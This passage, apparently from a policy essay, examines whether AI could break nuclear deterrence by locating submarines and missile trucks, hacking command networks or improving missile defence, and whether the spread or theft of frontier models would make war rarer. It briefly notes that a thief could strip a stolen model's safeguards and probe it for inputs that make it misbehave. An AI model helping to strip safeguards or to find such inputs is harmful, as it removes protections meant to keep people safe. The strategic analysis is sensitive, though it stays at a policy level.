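| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
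|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

In practice, warheads survive or are destroyed in groups. A missile submarine can carry up to 20 missiles with as many as eight warheads each, so an attacker that misses one submarine may face 160 warheads. But Britain's nuclear weapons are all based on submarines, and usually just one is on patrol, so an attacker that found it could come close to disarming the country.

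Strategists disagree about whether a nearly perfect strike is worth anything. Most academics think it isn't, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On the scale used earlier, if a strike cut the expected loss from 100 to 10, the confidence an attacker needs would fall from 99% to 91%. That is still a demanding standard for an operation nobody can rehearse, but a government that already expected a nuclear war might accept it.

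### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are very hard to find because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of water, which blocks radar and distorts sound. They are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that mean little separately, such as faint sounds, small magnetic disturbances and the slight wakes that radar satellites might pick up. Pimpale thinks AI is well suited to this because most of the work is software. But every sensor has physical limits. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range requires eight times the sensitivity. In 2017 China developed a detector that could reportedly work from 6 kilometres away. Covering ten million square miles would take about 230,000 of them, even with no overlap. Satellite lasers can reach perhaps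 200 metres down, but not through cloud, and neither lasers nor radar can find a submarine under sea ice.

A country can also make its submarines harder to find. A submarine can go deeper or slow down, and its navy can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where their warships can hunt for an enemy's sensors. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

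The American success in tracking Soviet submarines gives some support to the view that AI could weaken second-strike forces. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and the US Navy listened for them there with microphones on the seabed. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who said the navy could do "a body count" of the Soviet boats. So an enemy can be able to track a navy's submarines for years. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and Winter-Levy doubts that the United States could ever have disarmed it completely.

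Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years. A new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design, so the defender would have to rely on tactics and decoys in the meantime.

Missiles on trucks are easier to find. Radar satellites can already detect a moving truck, but they pass over any one place only about every half hour. The United States plans to start launching a denser network in 2028. AI can sort through the images much faster than human analysts. Russia and China keep these trucks in known garrisons in peacetime, which is one reason Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be the most feasible kind.

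Once the trucks disperse in a crisis, an attacker that locates one must still get the location to a weapon and the weapon to the truck, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. During a missile's half-hour flight, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was at launch. The attacker would have to solve this problem for every truck at once.

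The defender's remedies are also cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy trucks, and Pimpale accepts that a country could put up wire-mesh tunnels within weeks or months. Pimpale replies that better sensors would then force the defender to build increasingly expensive tunnels, until its mobile missiles were hardly mobile. Even with that expense and loss of mobility, the missiles could still survive.

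### Stopping the order to fire

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites, aircraft and command posts. AI would add little to an attack on some of them, such as certain command bunkers 700 metres underground, which are hard to destroy even when their location is known.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect second-strike forces, and AISI's hacking tests in 2026 make the concern more serious. Still, nuclear networks are probably among the best defended, and many have no connection to the internet. Isolation doesn't make them safe, since Stuxnet reached Iranian machines that were also cut off from the internet. But an attacker would need lasting access, and a defender who discovered it might think a first strike was beginning. The attacker also couldn't test its code on the real network. Outsiders can't say how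 long such an operation would take to prepare, because the details of these networks are secret.

Even a successful attack on communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* both accept that retaliation could go ahead without the national leadership, but argue that a delay would give the attacker more time to destroy the remaining weapons. An attack on communications therefore also depends on finding and destroying the submarines and missile trucks.

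### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker could not easily rely on missile defence to stop the warheads that survived an imperfect first strike. Decoys would hide them for most of their half-hour flight, and interceptors would have to hit them while they travelled at about 20 times the speed of sound.

The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. Against the ten surviving warheads in the example above, that allows four or five shots at each. If the shots are independent and there are no decoys, the chance of stopping all ten is about 72%, but the attacker needs something closer to 99%. If each warhead has four convincing decoys, the interceptors face 50 objects, and about five of the ten warheads get through.

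AI might improve these odds by recognising decoys and making interceptors cheaper. However, the software would have to learn from data about rivals' decoys, and rivals hide that data and could falsify it during their missile tests.

The two sides disagree most about cost. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI and cheap rockets could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released decoys. But most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment, so *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600. At that rate, 100,000 could stop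 about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, and far fewer modern ones, whose engines burn out sooner. That might be enough against a few surviving missile trucks, but would leave little margin against a submarine with 20 modern missiles.

Pimpale estimates that such a defence would take three to five years to build, and nobody could hide the work. Rivals would have time to build more missiles or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile interceptor could stop.

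### How large a lead, and for how long?

Both sides accept that AI would not break deterrence through a single invention and that the defender would respond, but they disagree about who would be faster. Winter-Levy compares the time it takes to turn AI progress into a military advantage with the time rivals need to adapt. Pimpale makes nearly the same comparison but expects a country with much better AI to answer each countermeasure before the defender can produce the next.

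Pimpale's own estimates don't all favour the attacker.

| Attacker's project | Time needed | Defender's answer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of submarines | 2–4 years | New submarines | 5–7 years |
| Satellites that track trucks | Possible today, with US launches from 2028 | Nets, mesh tunnels and decoys | Weeks to months |
| Defence against a weakened reply | 3–5 years | More warheads | China has added about 80 a year |

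China went from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says it is on course for around 1,500 by 2035. At the recent pace, China would add 320 warheads during the four years a rival might spend on missile defence. A strike that destroyed 95% of the arsenal would then leave 46 warheads instead of 30.

Pimpale estimates that America currently leads China in AI by about seven months, which is much less time than any of these construction projects would take. For the plan to work, the lead would have to grow to several years, or factories would have to become much faster. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI would speed up work on the next generation and governments would guard their secrets more closely.

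The scenario takes place between 2032 and 2038, when AI does most programming and routine office work. Its assumption about software already looks cautious, since the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Shipyards and rocket factories have not sped up nearly as much. Pimpale names mass production as the central technical uncertainty, along with the difficulty of coordinating such a large attack for months without a leak.

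*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers how far behind each defender would be and concludes that the United States could probably not disarm China, which could use its own AI industry to protect its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so according to the essay, it would probably be safe for a while and then decline as richer rivals outgrow it. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons to destroy and depend more on others for trade.

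The part about smaller powers is convincing, and it weakens Waltz's claim that even a poor country can easily protect a small force. The prediction about Russia is more doubtful, because economic weakness doesn't remove an arsenal. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they have rarely forced it to give up anything it cares about. The essay suggests that a far stronger country could make one small demand after another, each too minor to justify nuclear war. This might work for a time, but the essay admits that nobody can predict which demand would provoke a leader to escalate.

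The strongest reason for concern is that AI could expose a rival's missiles without any new hardware. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. If a new model suddenly located a rival's missiles in that material, the rival would see no new satellites or interceptors and would have no reason to start putting up nets to hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could leave a rival exposed in this way for a time.

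Using the window would still mean firing hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on an untested program to have found all of the rival's. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system that reported 100% certainty. There is good reason to doubt such a system, because the rival could be deliberately deceiving it, as with Geist's "fog of war machine". The United States also had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. But a president who thought the rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might be less patient.

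The published analysis therefore supports a fairly confident judgement for the largest nuclear powers if AI leads last only months. It supports less confidence if a lead lasts several years, particularly if AI speeds up manufacturing as much as it has sped up programming.

### What the winner of the AI race would gain

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) leave open whether AGI will break deterrence, but argue that the answer matters more than who builds AGI first. If nuclear arsenals remain secure, the winner of that race won't rule the world. It could win more wars in third countries, because nuclear powers don't normally threaten each other with nuclear attack over such wars. A United States that lost the race might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

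If AGI threatens nuclear arsenals, Goldstein and Salib expect danger whoever wins. Countries that feared being disarmed might let more officers order a launch, or set their missiles to fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to stop them. A desperate state might threaten to damage the global climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which missile defence could not prevent.

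These measures would be dangerous even if the feared disarming strike were impossible. Winter-Levy argues that milder measures also carry risks, because trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites have more accidents and crews that keep radio silence are harder to call back. So AI could make nuclear war more likely by frightening governments into taking such measures, even if their weapons could still survive an attack.

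### Better warning and tougher forces

A defender could also use AI to search its own command system for weaknesses before an enemy does, and use underwater sensors to protect its submarines from the boats that hunt them. Horowitz suggests that a country with few weapons might put some on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that could stay out for months, although it would have less control over them.

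AI could also recognise a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders a few more minutes to think. But no one has data from a real nuclear war, so engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks. Even rare false alarms could outnumber real attacks. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 100,000 and the system always detects it, but it also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Only one alarm in eleven would then be real. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise this to one in two.

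Someone has to question warnings of a nuclear attack, because they can be false. In 1983, a Soviet warning system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the computer. In experiments he cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed problems the aid didn't flag and followed its advice even when other evidence showed the advice was wrong.

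### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to most accounts, a person still made the final decision. Pimpale cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners briefly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it because of the risk of accidental war. Some American writers want the United States to build its own Dead Hand using AI.

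How much such a system adds depends on how vulnerable the leadership is. On the earlier scale, if a country already has an even chance of retaliating, automation would raise the confidence an attacker needs by only one percentage point. For a country whose chance of retaliating would fall to 10% after a strike on its leaders, automation would raise it from 91% to 99%. Both countries would also take on the risk that the system launches by accident. If automation added a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 3%. For a country with well-protected submarines and commanders, that risk far outweighs the added deterrence.

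A government might also want automation to make its threats more frightening. Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this in three experiments. They set out the design in a preprint, *Out of the Loop* (2025), and published the study in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. People controlled the launch in one form of the threat, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

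In the first experiment, even without automation, the explicit threat raised the share of participants who thought Russian nuclear use was likely if NATO crossed the line from 35% to 56%, and reduced support for crossing it from 54% to 45%. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Sample | Nuclear use seen as more likely | Less willing to cross the line | Accident seen as more likely |
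|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

The second experiment was a harder test because it omitted the statement that a computer, instead of Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs read the same milder wording, and each saw both kinds of threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39% for both but were still less willing to defy the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would then be easier to justify to voters.

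The results are weaker for the people who would be closest to the decision, and an MP faces no consequences for a hypothetical answer. The scenario also confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government would struggle to prove this, as it would with most claims about its AI. The experiments tested a threat meant to protect a conquest, so they provide little evidence on whether automation helps to deter an attack on a country's own cities. They do give some reason to fear that an aggressive government would see an advantage in automation.

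### Which countries would take the risk?

Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a country is in its second-strike force, the more cautiously it will adopt AI in its nuclear forces. A confident government has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first half hour of a war might accept the risk. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be especially tempted.

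American policy fits this argument. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia fits less neatly. It has a very large arsenal but is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike isn't the only thing that matters. He also acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in this area.

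Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as they should. A country that felt threatened during the first stage would be the most likely to install a system that wasn't ready. If the argument is right, a state that uses AI to hunt for its rival's missiles gives that rival a reason to automate, and then faces the danger of a mistaken launch.

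Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that a US defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus on human control, but warns that regulation is falling behind the technology. A leader could keep to the Biden–Xi statement and still have only a few minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China could also agree on how people should be involved in early warning.

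## Would the spread or theft of frontier models make war rarer?

A state that fears a rival's AI may try to build, copy or steal a frontier model. Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer, but his argument would apply to AI only if two conditions held. First, a small force must protect its owner about as well as a large one. Trachtenberg, in The National Interest, quotes Waltz as writing that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". Second, the spread must be slow. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) quotes his view that gradual spread is "better than no spread and better than rapid spread".

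### Small forces

A country with ten warheads can deter a superpower with thousands, because its missiles don't have to defeat the superpower's missiles. AI agents, however, have to get past defences that the rival's AI maintains, so it matters how many each side can run. Suppose two states run the same model, but one has 72% of the world's AI computing power and the other has 10%, roughly the American and Chinese shares. The first state can run about seven copies for every one the second runs, both to attack and to search its own networks for flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that even if states had equally capable models, the one that could deploy them more widely would have an economic and military advantage.

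A small AI force can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A poor country could afford to harass a rich one at that price. But it would have to threaten ruin to deter an invasion, and the rich country's larger supply of chips would make that threat much harder to carry out.

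### How fast models spread

Waltz counted seven nuclear powers in the first 35 years of the nuclear age, and there are nine today. He called this slow spread fortunate because rapid changes can unsettle relations between states. The need for skilled teams and years of steady funding also kept out some of the most worrying candidates. Waltz thought unstable governments were the least likely to start a bomb programme because they have to concentrate on immediate survival.

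Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives a longer lag for another Chinese model. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

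| Tester | Ability | Open model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

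*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a shaken Silicon Valley. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported weaker results in cyberattacks. The testers gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an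 average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. So the gap looks wider in a skill that a military would care about. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, like the one behind OpenAI's mathematics results.

Models can spread without anyone publishing or stealing weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is often legitimate, since companies like Google routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,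 intel agencies warn* (2026). Mahmood told a House committee that the method produces near-frontier models without the cost of inventing them. But a company that relies on distillation needs access to each new American model, and its copy comes out later than the original.

Models therefore don't meet Waltz's second requirement, because they spread within months. Computing power spreads much more slowly. Many countries and private groups can soon get a model good enough to cause trouble, but few can get enough chips to use it on the scale of a great power.

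### What a thief would get

A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model would have its full abilities on the day of the theft, and could remove the safeguards and run the model where the owner couldn't watch. But the thief would still need chips, and would lack the data, code and staff that the owner uses to train the next model, as well as some of the tools and experience that make the current one work well.

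The victim of a theft would still have its model, but it would lose its lead for a time, and it would lose the secrecy of the model's weaknesses. The thief could look for inputs that make the model fail or misbehave. It could also run the model against its own networks and fix the flaws that the victim's agents would have used. If the victim relied on that model for retaliation, the loss of secrecy might be the most serious.

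How long the theft helps depends on whether the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. Suppose the victim leads by seven months, which is Pimpale's estimate of the American lead over China, and both sides otherwise advance at the same pace. In the right-hand column, the stolen model makes the thief's research 50% faster until the thief's own models overtake it.

| Months after the theft | Victim's lead if the thief only runs the stolen model | Victim's lead if the model also speeds up the thief's research |
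|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 7 | 7 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 | 7 months | 4.7 months |

A thief that only runs the stolen model will be as far behind after seven months as it was before the theft. To keep up, it would have to steal each new model, and the victim might improve its security after the first theft.

Soviet spying on the atomic bomb had a more lasting effect. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spying. The Soviet Union couldn't use the design until it had found uranium and built reactors. But once it had bombs, American progress didn't make them less destructive.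 Even after the United States tested a hydrogen device several hundred times as powerful in 1952, the older Soviet bomb could still destroy any city it reached.

A stolen model would be useful within days to a state with enough chips, but it would lose much of its military value as the victim's defences improved. Stealing training methods would be closer to Fuchs's espionage, because the thief could apply them to one model after another, though it would still need the computing power to keep training.

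The thief would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because a victim that knew about it could close the leak and change its plans. But a stolen model can't deter a victim that doesn't know the thief has it. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the 1949 Soviet test within days, so Washington soon knew that it had lost its nuclear monopoly. Copying a model's files releases no debris for the victim to detect.

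### Peace through a narrower gap

Parity might still make war less likely. If theft or open models shrink any state's lead, governments have less reason to fear permanent domination and therefore less reason to attack preventively. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of permanent domination from 50% to 10% raised the confidence needed for a first strike from 74% to 94%.

Having the same model could also help rivals agree about their relative strength. Each could test the model instead of guessing what the other had, so they would be less likely to both expect to win a war. But they would still have to guess at each other's unreleased models, defences and plans.

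These are real benefits, but a narrower gap removes only one motive for war, the fear of domination, while assured retaliation makes an attack ruinous whatever the motive. Even between countries with equal AI, a government with no fear of domination might still want a neighbour's territory, and it would need far less confidence to risk AI retaliation than to risk nuclear retaliation.

A state that relies on AI parity for deterrence also has to keep up with its rivals, whereas a state with secure missile submarines can fall years behind in AI and still deter an invasion.

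### Agreements to hold the balance

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM is meant to make parity permanent. An international body would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, develop advanced models there and share them with its members. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could remotely switch off a dangerous project, so a great power and its allies couldn't protect it. As in the original MAIM proposal, states could still attack the sites with missiles, for instance if someone captured the international body.

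This would give smaller countries far more influence than a balance between the United States and China would. But the leading states would have to give up their lead, and a hostile bloc with 30% of the votes, or a hacker who broke into the system, might use the off switch to disable everyone else's AI just before a war. The last resort would still be missile strikes, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power.

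Aarne and Petrie examine a more technical approach: building a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block forbidden work. States could use such chips to support two kinds of guarantee. A "balance of power" guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of training runs, sharing access to the best models or giving rivals a veto. A "sovereignty" guarantee would let the leader advance but bar it from threatening other states' independence, and above all from undermining their nuclear deterrents.

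Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee to a balance of power guarantee because they could keep most of the benefits of their lead. Lagging states have reason to refuse it, because nobody can list in advance every technology that might threaten a nuclear force, and by the time an unexpected one appeared, the lagging states might be too weak to bargain. Yet the sovereignty guarantee is closer to Waltz's argument because it would preserve assured retaliation, while a balance of power guarantee would only limit the gap between leading and lagging states.

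Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding one, and with 5,000 the chance would exceed 99%. But a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it. So the inspections would be better at catching large-scale cheating than at preventing theft.

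States would also need a reason to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if states value winning the race at no more than 1.5 times the present balance, and breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, even a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep them in the agreement. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the present balance is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, a state that breaks the agreement expects 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, before the risk of catastrophe is counted. An 11% risk wipes out the gain. If the state values winning at 3, however, the risk has to reach 56%. The agreement would be most fragile if leaders believed that winning the race would let them dominate the world, which is the same belief that makes them want guarantees.

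### The dangerous interval

Waltz knew that a state acquiring nuclear weapons might provoke an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered striking China's early programme. While a country obviously has no bomb, an attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation, but the victim can usually rebuild. Waltz thought Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor had made Arab states more determined and more secretive. Once the country may have a few bombs, the attacker could lose a city.

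A new nuclear power therefore gets through the most dangerous period once, but an AI power might face a similar period with every new generation of models, because a rival's next advance could put it at risk again. Theft could also shift the balance suddenly, and a victim that expected to lose its lead might be tempted to use that lead while it still had it. Bombing the thief's data centres would reduce its computing power but wouldn't recover the weights, since copies could be anywhere.

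More AI powers would also make the balance harder to judge. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, because each knew who threatened it and depended little on allies. He didn't expect nuclear weapons to change this, partly because allies' nuclear forces "do not add up". AI resources do add up to some extent, because allies can pool chips, share models and warn each other about flaws. A change of alliance could therefore shift the balance in a way that adding a few French warheads to the American arsenal never did.

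### Users whom nobody can threaten

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make weak states careful. He thought a nuclear-armed Libya would have had to be careful even in what it said, because the victim of an anonymous nuclear attack might blame Libya and strike back. That reasoning depends on there being few suspects. An anonymous cyberattack using a model that anyone can download would have many, and a government that retaliates on suspicion may hit the wrong country.

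A criminal or terrorist group may have no territory to retaliate against. Suppose fear of retaliation keeps each of nine nuclear powers to a 0.1% chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then about 0.9%. If 10,000 private groups had the means to cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so that year, the chance that at least one does would be about 10%. Today's open models don't give a group the power to ruin a country by hacking. Biological weapons are a greater worry, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

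Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue is probably right about technology companies and the critic about hospitals and water utilities, which update their software far more slowly.

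Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. UK AISI therefore treats open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. The lag is currently roughly four to seven months, after which attackers whom nobody can threaten with retaliation get similar abilities.
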